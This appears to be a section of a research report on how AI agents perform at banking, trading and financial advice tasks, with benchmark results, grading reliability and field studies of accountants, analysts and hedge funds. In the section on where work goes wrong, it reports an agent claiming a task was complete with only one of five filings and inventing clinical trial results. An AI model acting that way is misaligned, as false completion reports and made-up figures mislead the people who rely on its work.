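A newer test, MBABench-2.0, covers more of finance and more recent agents. Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability*, describe its 101 tasks, which come from fields that include investment banking, commercial banking and wealth management. They estimate the longest task would take an experienced modeller 33 hours. The agent receives a workbook with data, assumptions, instructions and questions, and a set of house standards like those a firm gives its staff. It must then design and build the financial model.

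In one task, the agent forecasts a company's daily income, balance sheet and cash flow over ten years, values the company and answers 130 questions. Each step is fairly simple, but small shortcuts cause errors. A cost of $100 a day comes to $3,100 in January and $2,800 in February, but an agent that divides the yearly $36,500 by 12 gets $3,041.67 for both. The valuation is also circular, because the discount rate depends on the value of the company's shares, which depends on the discount rate. The agent has to start with a guess and recalculate until the two are consistent.

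Only Claude Fable 5.1, running in Cowork, answered all 130 questions correctly. It still failed the task because it had hard-coded the dates and the ten-year horizon, and the workbook broke when the main inputs changed substantially. An analyst would have had to rebuild part of the workbook to move the deal by six months.

A workbook passes if every answer is right and it fails no more than eight of the other criteria, including at most one of the most important. There are 129 criteria, though some don't apply to every task. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra running in Codex, passed 16% of tasks. It attempted each of the 101 tasks once, so chance alone could move that figure by about seven points either way. Judged only on correct answers, the best agent succeeded on 59% of the tasks rated medium or harder and 45% of the hardest group.

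Small lapses add up here, as they did with the long lists of business rules in the planning-system tests. If all 128 criteria other than correct answers applied and mistakes were independent, an agent that met each criterion 95% of the time would stay within the limits on about 39% of its workbooks. At 90%, it would do so on about 2%. The average score doesn't show how often lapses push a workbook past the limits. Returning the starting file unchanged earns about 50 points out of 100, and Fable 5.1 in Claude Code averaged 90.1 at its highest effort setting.

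Poeltl and colleagues don't give a human pass rate, so their test doesn't show how many human analysts would meet its standard. They argue that the rate would depend on how experienced the modellers were, how long they had and whether anyone reviewed their work. They also argue, reasonably, that a quality standard should reflect what the job requires.

### Where the work goes wrong

Lau and colleagues used a language model, with some human review, to find the first serious mistake in each of GPT-5.4's failed attempts on BankerToolBench. The mistake was faulty code or spreadsheet formulas in 41% of these attempts and faulty financial reasoning in 27%. GPT-5.4 gave up searching for data in 18% and invented data in 13%.

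A habit that works in software can cause problems in a bank. When asked to model Datadog buying PagerDuty, the agent did all the calculations in a Python script and pasted the results into the workbook as fixed numbers. In a software project, the script would be the product and anyone could rerun it, but a banker gets only the workbook, so nothing updates when she changes the purchase price. The work scored 22 out of 100. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 made the same mistake throughout the benchmark.

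In another task, the agent needed five filings to compare a company's bonds with those of its rivals. Four downloads failed, with an error message that named the tool to use instead. The agent repeated the failed requests, gave up and reported the job complete with only one of the five filings. While compiling a table of competing drugs, the agent noted that it needed a better source for one drug, found none and made up trial results. Invented figures may be the most dangerous failure because they look the same as real ones.

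Some mistakes came from a lack of banking knowledge. For example, the agent added $75 million of cost savings to revenue instead of subtracting them from costs. Scores rose significantly when bankers added the relevant conventions and a description of the expected layout to their requests, but this requires bankers to write far more than they would for a colleague.

Training can supply some of the missing knowledge. When Lau and colleagues trained two small open models on 80 of the tasks, the models' scores on the other 20 rose from 1–3% to 11–14%. The trained models also used their tools more often. They were still useless to a bank, but the rubrics worked as a training signal.

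The newest agents fail for different reasons. Poeltl and colleagues sorted every MBABench-2.0 attempt with a wrong answer by its cause:

| Main cause | All 20 agents | 12 Claude and GPT agents | 8 other agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread instructions or poor professional judgement | 72% | 85% | 52% |
| Errors in building or delivering the workbook | 26% | 13% | 47% |

In one case of misreading, an agent paid staff a full monthly salary twice a month. Another agent showed poor judgement when it repaid debt from cash and ignored an unused credit line. Some agents also missed obviously absurd results. One let the share of customers using a product grow past 100%, which made its market estimate about 50 times too large.

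The categories differ from those in BankerToolBench, so the figures don't show a precise trend. Still, stronger agents seem to make fewer of the errors that better programming would fix. Further gains in coding may therefore help agents less than training in how bankers interpret a request.

### Software as a grader

People can't grade thousands of workbooks against 100 or more criteria each, so these benchmarks use AI for most of the grading. BankerToolBench's grader is an agent that opens the files, checks formulas and runs code. Lau and colleagues compared it with bankers on 1,356 criteria from 13 tasks. The agent matched the bankers' agreed verdict 88.2% of the time, while two bankers grading separately matched each other 84.6%.

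The grader is somewhat lenient. It passed 18.6% of the criteria that the bankers had failed, and failed about 7% of those they had passed. If these error rates held across the benchmark and all criteria counted equally, GPT-5.4's score of 58.1 would be about 53 under the bankers' grading.

In side-by-side comparisons, many bankers forgot to check whether the key cells contained formulas, and admitted it only when the researchers asked. *MBABench* (Yen, Poeltl and colleagues, 2026), the predecessor of MBABench-2.0, describes an agent that added up the wrong four quarters and got the right answer by luck. Checking only the final answer would have missed the error, but the AI grader caught it. That grader agreed with experts 92% of the time. The newer one for MBABench-2.0 agrees with them 96.4% of the time but misses about 11% of real violations.

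A rubric can also miss false statements in an answer that does what the user asked and reasons soundly. *AgenticFinBench* (2026), a set of 230 financial requests, mostly in Chinese, adds a check on each factual claim. The checker first looks for support in the agent's own searches and calculations, then looks for outside evidence if that support is missing or conflicting. This check lowered the leading agent's score by 7.58 points and moved it to fourth place.

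Scores from different graders aren't safely comparable. When Poeltl and colleagues replaced their grader with a stronger model, scores fell by about two points. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, has run BankerToolBench on its newer M3 model, but with other harnesses and one of its own models as the grader. Its results therefore can't show how much agents have improved since GPT-5.4.

### Shorter tasks and higher scores

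Agents do much better when the task is short and has one right answer. Vals AI's *Finance Agent* tests models on research tasks for financial analysts. On 19 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led version 2.1 with 69.47%, at a computing cost of $4.83 per test. Inkling 2 Small scored 67.54% at $0.18 per test. For this kind of work, a bank would pay about 27 times as much for about two more percentage points of accuracy. The leaderboard does not compare models with human analysts.

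Lau and colleagues estimate that the average task in their own test takes an expert five hours, compared with 16 minutes in the original Finance Agent test. They estimate 1.4 hours for the banking tasks in APEX-Agents, a test from the company Mercor. When they examined those banking tasks, only 17% required the agent to produce a file.

Mercor's *Best AI models for investment banking analyst agents* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.7 Flash completed 71.3% of 160 banking tasks on its first attempt. In a sample task, the agent changes a finished merger model to produce eight numbers and passes only if all eight are right. This is a strict test of the answers, but it doesn't cover most of what a colleague would need from the workbook. Mercor says that agents still can't reliably build a complex model from scratch and that senior analysts outperform them on precise work, though it gives no score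 for the analysts.

| Test | Human time per task | What the agent has to do | What counts as success | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent v2.1 | 16 minutes in the original version | Research a question | A correct answer | 69.5% |
| APEX-Agents, banking | 1.4 hours on average | Mostly give answers, sometimes files | Every criterion met | 71.3% |
| BankerToolBench | 5 hours on average, up to 21 | Produce workbooks, slides and reports | At least 80 points out of 100 | 16% |
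| MBABench-2.0 | Up to 33 hours | Build a complete workbook | All answers right, few other faults | 16% |

The two 16% figures aren't equivalent, because they come from models about half a year apart and from different rules. Task length doesn't explain all of the differences either. GPT-5.4's work on the same 100 banking tasks could be reported as 58 points, 16% acceptable or 2% free of critical errors. The bankers rated 0% of the work ready to send, though their ratings also covered Opus 4.6.

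The finance tasks in GDPval, OpenAI's test across 44 occupations, take about seven hours on average, but Lau and colleagues' bankers thought the tasks left out key parts of the job, such as gathering context. Experts compare two finished pieces of work and choose the better one. This captures qualities that a rubric may miss and allows a direct comparison with a professional's work. But a preference doesn't show that either piece is good enough to send. Some developers replace the experts with automated scoring, as MiniMax did with the public GDPval tasks, so two "GDPval" scores may measure different things.

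Exam questions are easier still for current models. *JFinBench* (2026) tests models on recent Japanese finance certification exams. GPT-6 Astra scored about 97% and Claude Fable 5 between 92% and 96%, depending on the harness. Analysts have to pass such exams too, but their daily work is not answering exam questions.

Knowing finance and working as an agent are also different skills. Mercor's *Best AI models for investment banking analysts* (2026) covers a separate test in which models answer single prompts with the documents attached. Gemini 3.5 Flash earned 67.4% of the available credit on that test but completed 11.9% of the APEX-Agents banking tasks. The tests have different tasks and scoring rules, so the gap is only approximate, but it suggests that the model's main weakness was using tools over many steps, which is the skill coding agents use most.

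Many of these scores come from companies with a commercial interest in the results. Handshake AI, which built BankerToolBench, supplies experts to AI companies to train and test models. Mercor sells grading by bankers. Both benefit if their tests show that models still need expert help. AI developers benefit from high scores. OpenAI, for example, published a test by its customer Model ML in which 43.3% of the slide decks made by GPT-5.6 Sol were ready for a professional's review, against 32.0% for Anthropic's Fable 5. University researchers led MBABench-2.0, but its funders include OpenAI and Anthropic. These interests don't make the scores wrong, but a bank should test agents on its own past assignments before relying on them.

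### Do the best coding models lead in finance?

If skill in code carries over to finance, models that rank high in one should tend to rank high in the other. Claude Fable 5.2 fits this pattern, with the top score on Finance Agent and in Anthropic's comparison on FrontierCode. OpenAI's models fit it less clearly. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked 27th on Finance Agent, with 60.75%, although it was the second most expensive to run of the top 38 models. GPT-6 Astra ranked 31st there but first on MBABench-2.0 when it ran in Codex, a coding harness.

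Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models, then, as long as there are no ties:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

A value of 1 means the two rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

BankerToolBench provides a rough comparison of this kind. Lau and colleagues recorded how often each model's tool calls failed, for instance because a script crashed. Terminal commands were the most common type of call and failed most often, so the failure rate partly reflects how well a model writes code.

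| Model | Tool calls that failed | BankerToolBench score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.3% | 58.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.6% | 56.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.3% | 53.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.3% | 53.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.0% | 52.3 |
| GLM 5 | 5.6% | 46.8 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 7.0% | 42.6 |
| Grok 4 | 7.7% | 31.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.0% | 29.4 |

Ranking the models from fewest to most failures gives almost the same order as ranking them by banking score. Only three models change places, the squared rank differences add up to 6, and Spearman's ρ is 1 − 36 ÷ 720 = 0.95. In these tasks, models that had fewer failures with code and tools also did better banking work. But the failures and scores come from the same attempts, and a crashed script can directly spoil a workbook, so a separate coding test would probably show a weaker correlation.

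According to MiniMax, Claude Opus 4.7 ranked above GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark. When the data company micro1 tested the same three models on finance tasks, their overall scores were similar. The lead in coding didn't become a clear lead in finance, but three models are too few to establish a pattern.

Rankings within finance can disagree just as much. Nine models appear on both Finance Agent and *JFinBench*, and their rankings on the two are practically unrelated (ρ = −0.15, using the exam scores from one common harness). With nine models, a correlation has to reach about 0.7 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. GPT-6 Astra is first of the nine in the exams and eighth on Finance Agent. Two tests that both involve finding information in financial material agree better. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* reports scores for GDP.xlsx, a test of answering questions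 from workbooks, and the four models that also appear on Finance Agent rank in nearly the same order on both (ρ = 0.8). The correlation between coding and finance would therefore depend heavily on which finance test is used.

An agent's score can also depend on its harness, the tools around the model. On MBABench-2.0, the same model's pass rate changed drastically between products such as Codex and ChatGPT, so a low rank may reflect the harness more than the model. The harness mattered less on BankerToolBench, where switching between three open-source harnesses moved scores by about two points at most. Small differences in score can also produce large differences in rank. On Finance Agent, fewer than 13 points separate first place from 38th.

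A high correlation would help a bank choose a model, but it wouldn't show that coding practice caused the skill in finance. Larger models with more training tend to be better at both, and developers also train models for finance directly. Lau and colleagues note that GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were the first leading models with public evidence of optimisation for investment banking. Only a training experiment like those described earlier, with banking tasks as the test, could isolate the effect of coding practice.

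## Tests of agents on trading and on advice to clients

In the most careful tests, language models that pick their own stocks have not beaten the market once their returns are adjusted for risk. The models do better at following a trading rule and at splitting up large orders. Tests of financial advice are much narrower, and they show that a model's advice depends heavily on the client's answer to one question, which clients often change.

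Trading combines three tasks. A trader might forecast that a $100 share will rise to $103, decide to put 2% of the fund into it, and then have to buy 200,000 shares without pushing up the price. An agent can be good at one task and bad at another. An agent that forecasts correctly still loses money if its position is so large that a brief fall forces it to sell. Most tests report only the final profit or loss, which depends on all three tasks.

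### Live contests

The startup Nof1 runs the best-known contest, Alpha Arena. *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes the first season, in which Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each in October 2025 to trade contracts on six cryptocurrencies. The money and the fees were real. Every two or three minutes, each model received prices and trading volumes, but no news, and decided whether to buy, bet on a fall, hold or close a position.

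The models could also bet several times the money they had. In one trade, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about $10,260 in its account and bought about $67,000 of bitcoin. The price rose by less than 3%, and the model made about $1,800, or 18% of its account. If the price had fallen by 1.5%, an automatic order would have closed the position at a loss of about $1,000.

When the season ended on 3 November, Qwen3 Max had $12,231 and DeepSeek $10,489, according to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*. The other four had between $4,126 (GPT-5) and $5,799. Together the six models lost about 30% of their money.

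A week before the end, Qwen and DeepSeek had both more than doubled their money. *Zero alpha* (Ross, 2025) simulated traders who made random bets with similar borrowing and a similar number of trades. About 10% of them did as well as the best model had at that point.

The next season began in November 2025 with $320,000, according to ForkLog's *New Season of AI Trading Tournament Kicks Off* (2025). Eight models traded US technology stocks for two weeks in four separate competitions. They lost about a third of the money, and only six of the 32 results were profitable (ThinkAdvisor, 2026). If each result were an independent coin flip, six or fewer would be profitable about once in 3,700 tries. But all the results came from the same two weeks and the same kind of stocks, so the same market conditions could have caused most of the losses.

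Some of the losses probably came from trading too much. Grok 4.20 made 158 trades in the competition it won, while Qwen made 1,418. If each trade moved a tenth of the account and cost 0.1% of the amount traded, Grok would have paid about 1.6% of its account in costs and Qwen about 14%. Every trade adds costs, so even a short contest can show that an agent trades too often.

In the Bloomberg article that ThinkAdvisor republished, Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, said that language models "can't really make money by themselves" and need a sophisticated harness and data platform. Nof1 sells a system for building trading agents, so it benefits if people believe this. The article also cites a blogger who tracked 11 trading contests and found that the median model made money in only two.

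### Luck in short records

A two-week contest can prove little about whether a trader is skilled or lucky. Under the test for luck described earlier, t = S × √n, a trader with a yearly Sharpe ratio (S) of 1 has a t-statistic of only about 0.2 after two weeks and needs about four years to reach the usual threshold of 2. The table shows the t-statistic for other ratios and lengths of record.

| Length of record | Ratio of 0.5 | Ratio of 1 | Ratio of 2 | Ratio of 3 |
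|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 50 trading days | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| One year | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Four years | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 |

Even a full year of trading leaves an agent's Sharpe ratio very uncertain. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) found that the 95% range for the ratio over about a year was typically 3.9 wide, as the formula predicts. A measured ratio of 1 is therefore consistent with a true ratio anywhere from about −1 to 3.

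The formula is also an easy test to pass, because it compares the trader only with cash. In a rising market, anyone who holds stocks can pass it. A bank would want to know whether the agent beat an index fund, and showing that takes more evidence.

*LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) ran 21 models on live prices for 50 trading days, from August to October 2025. All of them made money on US stocks, with returns of 1.8% to 6.3%. But the simulation charged no trading costs. The table of results also omits the index, so the gains may only reflect a rising market. The best Sharpe ratio was 2.64, which over 50 days gives a t-statistic of about 1.2. The models also bet on Polymarket, a prediction market for events such as a US recession, and 17 of the 21 lost money. Their success on stocks had almost no relation to their success on Polymarket.

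*StockBench* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on trading 20 large US stocks from March to June 2025, also without trading costs. According to the abstract, most models struggled to beat holding the stocks, but in the paper's results eight of the 13 earned more than the 0.4% from holding. The best earned 2.5%, and a gap of two points over four months doesn't settle whether models can beat holding. In a further comparison, every model did worse than holding when the market fell and better when it rose.

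These tests show no sign that general ability or coding skill carries over to trading. Yu and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.05 between models' stock returns and their scores on LMArena, a general leaderboard. In StockBench, Qwen3-Coder, which specialises in programming, earned 0.2%, while a general model from the same family earned 2.4%, though that difference could easily be luck.

*When Agents Trade* (2025) reports a live test with the opposite result, in which agents often beat buying and holding. Its most striking result is a 41% return on Tesla shares with a Sharpe ratio of 6.47. A ratio that high would give a t-statistic of 2, enough to pass the test for luck, in about five weeks. But it was one of many combinations of agent, model and asset, and the best of many results is often lucky. If 21 unskilled traders made independent bets, there would be a 38% chance that at least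 one reached a t-statistic of 2.

### Models that remember past prices

Testing agents on past prices gives a longer record, but a model's training data may include information about those prices. *Look-Ahead-Bench* (2026) cites research in which GPT-4o recalled closing values of the S&P 500 index to within 1% but made far larger errors for dates after its training data ended.

*Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested five published trading agents, all built on GPT-4o, in two six-month periods when the market rose by almost the same amount, 13.8% and 13.4%. The model's training data covered the first period, in 2021, but not the second, in 2024. The agents' returns were 50% to 72% lower in the second. The two periods may have differed in other ways, but another experiment also suggests that the agents relied on the model's memory of its training data. When the researchers changed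 the news, prices and other inputs, one agent still made the same prediction 82% of the time.

A test can also let a trading rule use future information if its timestamps are imprecise. Wang tried a simple rule that buys after good company news and bets on a fall after bad news. When the test matched headlines to prices by date, the rule earned 0.32% per trade. Many of those headlines had come out after the market closed, so the rule was trading at prices from before the news. With the correct times, it lost 0.07% per trade.

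Researchers can avoid the memory problem by testing only on dates after a model's training data end, but that leaves a short period to test. They can also hide names and dates. *From Knowing to Doing* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that was given only price data labelled with company names, yet called one company a "defensive blue-chip" and proposed buying more of it. When the names were hidden and the numbers left unchanged, it declined to trade in all 25 trials.

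Li and colleagues took an approach closer to what coding agents do, in which a model writes a trading strategy as a program instead of making each trade itself. *AlphaForgeBench* (2026) tests models in the same way. A program applies the same rule every day, and a person can read it. This doesn't completely remove the problem, because a model that remembers a boom in chip stocks can write a rule that favours them.

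### Longer tests with the names hidden

Zhu and colleagues tested ten leading models on 300 large Chinese stocks over more than two years. The agents saw prices and figures calculated from them, but no news or company accounts. Wang tested six small and mid-size models in three periods of the US market, and gave them headlines as well. Both studies deducted trading costs and filled each order at the next day's opening price.

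The table compares KTD-Fin and rta-bench-1 with the two shorter tests. The rta-bench-1 figures are each model's average across the runs with hidden names.

| Test | Period | Stocks | Trading costs | Agents' returns | Return from holding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StockBench | Mar–Jun 2025 | 20 US | None | −2.8% to 2.5% | 0.4% |
| LiveTradeBench | Aug–Oct 2025 | 15 US | None | 1.8% to 6.3% | Not in its results table |
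| KTD-Fin | Jan 2024–Apr 2026 | 300 Chinese | Included | −24.2% to 85.3% | 36.9% |
| rta-bench-1 | Jan–Nov 2026 | 56 US | Included | −0.6% to 8.1% | 12.1% |
| rta-bench-1 | 2022 | 56 US | Included | −8.4% to 1.4% | −18.6% |
| rta-bench-1 | 2020 | 56 US | Included | 0.9% to 25.4% | 17.2% |

Five of the ten models in KTD-Fin beat the index, and all six in rta-bench-1 beat it in 2022. To see whether that took skill, both studies split the returns into parts. In simplified form:

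Return above cash = α + β × (market's return above cash) + returns from styles + luck

Here β measures how strongly the portfolio moves with the market. Styles are broad types of stock, such as those that have risen recently. Alpha (α) is the rest of the return, the part that could come from picking the right companies. An agent that kept half its money in cash in 2022 would have lost about half as much as the market without any skill. The agents in rta-bench-1 held an average of 44% of their money in stocks that year. They also leaned away from growth stocks, which fell further than the market, so they lost much less than the index without picking better companies.

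The most profitable model in KTD-Fin, Qwen3.6-Plus, gained an average of 70.3% across its runs. The market contributed 41.8 points and investment styles added 29.2, while stock selection lost 0.7. The 85.3% in the table is its median run. Nine of the ten models lost money through stock selection, and the tenth, Claude Opus 4.7, gained 0.2 points. Even the worst models gained at least 11 points from styles, though choosing the right style at the right time could also be a skill. An older kind of machine-learning model, trained on earlier prices, gained 86.6% with much smaller losses along the way.

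Wang ran the six models 91 times and found no run with a statistically significant alpha. Alpha averaged −2.3% a year and ranged from −4.7% to 0.1%. The agents also timed the 2020 crash badly. They had 69% of their money in stocks at the market's peak in February, 14% at its low in March and only 42% at the end of June, after much of the recovery. A simple trend-following rule earned more than any model in 2020 and 2026.

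News didn't help the agents either. In StockBench, one model's return fell from 1.9% to 1.4% without news, a drop well within the normal variation between that model's runs. Wang repeated the comparison 18 times with two models and found almost no difference in returns, even when the agents received headlines about the wrong companies.

These results don't prove that the agents lack skill. In Wang's test, the alpha from a single year-long run has a standard error of about 7.2 percentage points, which shrinks with the square root of the number of years. An agent that truly beat the market by 2% a year would need about 52 years to reach a t-statistic of 2, although that gain would be worth $20 million a year to a $1 billion fund. The average over many runs is stronger evidence, but it covers only three periods and none of the largest current models.

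Public tests may also miss the best agents. Jim Moran, the blogger who tracked the 11 contests, told Bloomberg that the same agents should do better inside a high-end hedge fund. In the public contests, they have little private research and their orders are executed less well. Alexander Izydorczyk of NX1 Capital has not seen a trading bot with a lasting advantage, but he expects anyone who builds one to keep quiet about it. The results of hedge funds that adopt AI are therefore an important check on these tests.

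Agents did follow rules well. When Wang told one model to keep 30% of its money in cash in uncertain markets, the share it held in stocks fell by an average of 30 percentage points, and fell in all six comparisons. Following such a rule is more like software work, because the instruction is clear and a program can check whether the agent obeyed it.

### Forecasts and orders

Models seem to know the basics of trading. Optiver, a trading firm, gave them the exam it sets its interns and reports in *Where AI trading models work (and where they still fall short)* that they can price simple scenarios and outline basic strategies.

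Agents may also be able to make useful forecasts. ThinkAdvisor reports a benchmark from Intelligent Alpha, a firm with a fund run by language models, in which ChatGPT correctly predicted the direction of companies' earnings estimates 68% of the time in late 2025. That result is hard to judge without a baseline, because if 60% of the estimates had gone up, always guessing "up" would have scored 60%.

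A trader also gains nothing from a correct forecast if the price already reflects it. In Wang's test, the five models that traded regularly all favored companies with good news. But the correlation between a company's news score and its return relative to the market over the next five days was 0.004, which is practically zero.

Betting on football is similar to trading, since the odds already reflect what most people know. Ars Technica's *AI models are terrible at betting on soccer* (2026) reports that models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic lost money over a simulated Premier League season, and contrasts these losses with the models' rapid progress in software.

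Order execution is more promising. In *Can Large Language Models Execute Parent Orders?*, Shen, Xu and colleagues (2026) had models split a large order into small ones. One part of their system plans how much to trade in each period, and another adjusts the amount every minute. They compared it with an even schedule, which would trade 200 shares a minute for an order of 6,000 shares over 30 minutes.

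In a simulation with April 2026 prices from the Shenzhen stock exchange, the better of two models beat the even schedule by about one basis point (0.01%), with an uncertainty range of 0.15 to 2.12 basis points. It beat the best older method by 0.65 basis points. The models cost about $30 to run on trades worth $35.6 million, where one basis point is about $3,560.

But the simulator fills orders of any size at the quoted price, so the test leaves out the main reason banks split orders, which is that large ones move the price. *Agentic Quantitative Trading* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that most evidence on execution by agents comes from simulations like this one. Still, an agent could learn execution more easily than stock picking, because it gets a score within the hour and a bank has thousands of orders over which to average out luck.

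### Advice that depends on one answer

Tests of advice are harder to design, because experts can disagree about the right portfolio for a client. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by testing consistency. It uses a US survey that asked the same people in 2007 and 2009 how much financial risk they were willing to take, and 41% chose a different answer the second time.

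The researchers gave seven current models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, the details of 800 of these households and asked what share of their savings should be in stocks. They asked once with the 2007 answer and once with the 2009 answer, keeping everything else the same. For households whose answer had changed, the recommended share moved by 24 to 35 percentage points, depending on the model. When the researchers repeated an identical request, it moved by 0.6 to 4.2 points.

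A one-step change on the survey's four-step scale changed the recommended share of stocks by 19.5 to 28.5 percentage points, which would be $39,000 to $57,000 for a client with $200,000. Rewording the request in three ways barely changed the size of these shifts.

Some of the change in people's answers was probably real, because the 2008 financial crisis fell between the two surveys. But the models' advice changed by a similar amount when the researchers used answers people gave six months apart, with no crisis in between.

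Advice should respond to what clients say, but not as if each answer were exact. A standard formula from test theory gives a better estimate of a client's true attitude:

Estimate = m + λ × (x − m), where λ = (ρ − R²) ÷ (1 − R²)

Here x is the client's answer and m is the answer predicted from the client's age, income and other facts. The correlation between the two surveys, ρ, is 0.47, and the facts explain 21% of the variation in answers (R² = 0.21), so λ is about 0.33. If the predicted answer is 2 and the client ticks 3, the best estimate is 2.33. Bakshi and colleagues calculate that discounting answers this way would make the swings 2.4 to 3.3 times smaller.

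Heavy reliance on one answer is also a problem for suitability, the legal requirement that advice fit the client. According to *One Size Fits None* (2026), an adviser has to consider both a client's willingness to take risk and their capacity for it, which depends on things like income and how soon they need the money. The paper found that models focus almost entirely on willingness. In an extreme case, when Bakshi and colleagues changed the risk answer to 0 out of 10 for 100 households, two models recommended no stocks for any of them, regardless of age or wealth.

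Bakshi and colleagues cite a study in which one model was about three times as sensitive to clients' stated risk tolerance as lay and professional human advisers were. Lower sensitivity doesn't make the humans better advisers. Other research they cite found that human advisers often give similar portfolios to clients with different profiles, which makes their advice consistent but not very personal.

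Warning the models that the client's answer is unreliable made some of them steadier, but it also raised the recommended share of stocks for clients unwilling to take any risk from 4% to 22%. Having the model ask the client to confirm the answer worked much better. In a scripted test, this reduced the average swing from 33.5 points to 1.9 when the client corrected the answer. The advice still changed when the client confirmed that their attitude had changed. Real clients may be less clear than a script, but a bank could easily add such a question, or have an adviser who uses the model ask it.

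### What the advice tests leave out

This evidence is much thinner than the evidence on analysts' work, where bankers wrote and graded whole assignments. Bakshi and colleagues asked for one percentage in a single reply, so their test can't show whether a model gets a client's taxes right, adds up a retirement plan correctly or favours certain products. They also didn't measure whether anyone would follow the advice or benefit from it.

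A bank can easily repeat the consistency test, because a program can change one answer and compare the results. A program can't test trust that an adviser and a client have built up over ten years in this way. In that time, the adviser may have learned that the client always says "cautious" after a bad week at work, or that the client's brother lost his house in 2008.

That kind of knowledge matters most when markets fall and a frightened client calls to sell everything. The agents in Wang's test sold most of their own stocks in the crash of March 2020. An adviser who persuades a client to wait may help more in that call than in years of choosing funds, but the client has to trust the adviser enough to listen.

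## Experiments and field studies with workers outside software

Office workers usually get more work done with AI, but their decisions don't reliably improve. In finance, accountants who used AI closed the books sooner, and equity analysts who used it published richer reports, but the analysts' forecasts became slightly less accurate. Most of the studies tested chat assistants or AI features inside other software, and only a few tested agents. Many used data from before 2025.

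### Accountants

Choi and Xie (2025), in *Human + AI in Accounting*, surveyed 277 accountants and studied records from 79 small and mid-size firms that use AI-based accounting software. The economics blog post *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025) gives many of the results. Accountants who used AI supported 55% more clients a week than those who didn't. Extensive users spent about 3.5 fewer hours a week on data entry and more time talking to clients and checking quality. AI users closed each month's books in about 14 days instead of nearly 22, and kept more detailed records.

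AI probably didn't cause all of the 55% difference. Suppose an accountant spends half of a 40-hour week on data entry. Saving 3.5 hours of data entry leaves 23.5 hours for everything else instead of 20, enough for about 18% more clients if each takes as much time as before. The rest would have to come from other time savings, longer hours or differences between the accountants. For example, those with many clients may be keener to adopt AI. Choi and Xie also ran a small randomized pilot, in which people with AI categorised transactions faster and more accurately. This makes it more likely that AI helps, but doesn't confirm the size of the gain.

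Murray (2025) reports in *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the “Boring” Stuff* that accountants used these tools mainly for bookkeeping and hardly at all for audits, tax strategy or valuation. Bookkeeping resembles software work because an accountant can check an entry against a bank statement in seconds.

### Equity analysts

In December 2023 the data company FactSet gave its subscribers an AI tool called Mercury at no extra cost. It answers questions using FactSet's databases and builds charts and presentations. *Generative AI for Analysts* (Xue, Zhang and Zhu, 2025) compares how reports that cite FactSet changed after the launch with how other reports changed. The data cover 46,853 report-company pairs from 413 teams of analysts between January 2022 and October 2024.

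After the launch, the FactSet reports drew on 26% more sources, covered 24% more topics and used 21% more methods of analysis than the other reports would suggest. They were also more likely to come out within three days of a company's earnings announcement. But the forecasts in them became less accurate by this measure:

Accuracy = (median error of all analysts − this analyst's error) ÷ standard deviation of all analysts' errors

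Accuracy fell by 0.157 standard deviations, measured on the forecast errors of analysts who covered the same company in the previous 90 days. If the standard deviation is 5 cents a share, the error grew by about 0.8 cents. Xue and colleagues compare this with the effect of tiredness in an earlier study, where accuracy fell by 0.225 with each additional forecast an analyst made on the same day.

The loss occurred mainly among analysts who covered many companies, worked in small teams or revised several forecasts in one day. A machine-learning model given the same information did not get worse, so the information was probably still good. The analysts seem to have had more of it than they could weigh properly, much as code reviewers had more code than they could read. Investors also reacted less to the reports, with abnormal trading around their release falling by 21% of its average.

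The study has no record of who used Mercury. An analyst may cite FactSet without opening Mercury, and one who doesn't cite FactSet may use ChatGPT. However, reports that cite Bloomberg and two other data companies showed no similar change, so a general trend among data platforms probably doesn't explain the result. Xue and colleagues also cite research in which AI tools improved forecasts. Their own result is therefore a warning about overloaded analysts, who might get more help from a newer agent that sorts conflicting evidence.

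### Hedge funds

The tests of trading agents left open whether AI works better inside a professional fund. Sheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Asset Management*, looked for signs of this in the holdings that US investment firms disclose every quarter. They measured how much of a fund's trading they could explain with ordinary financial data, then how much more they could explain by adding ChatGPT's reading of companies' conference calls. If financial data explain 20% of the variation in a fund's trades and both together explain 23%, the fund's reliance on AI is three percentage points.

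By this method, 21% of hedge funds used generative AI in 2022 and nearly 60% did in 2024. Funds at the 75th percentile of reliance on generative AI had risk-adjusted returns 2 to 4 percentage points a year higher than funds at the 25th. Trades that matched ChatGPT's signals returned an average of 2.57% a quarter, compared with 0.35% for trades that didn't.

This evidence is encouraging but indirect. A fund whose human analysts read conference calls much as ChatGPT does would also look like an adopter. That may partly explain the 21% in 2022, because ChatGPT came out only that November. Programmers could use the underlying model earlier, though. But the link between reliance and returns became stronger after ChatGPT's release, and fund managers' survey answers about their use of AI matched the measure fairly well.

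The gains went to large, older and more active hedge funds, especially those that had already hired AI specialists. Smaller and younger hedge funds showed no significant gains, and neither did investment firms that weren't hedge funds. The last result is probably the most relevant to a bank's ordinary investment funds.

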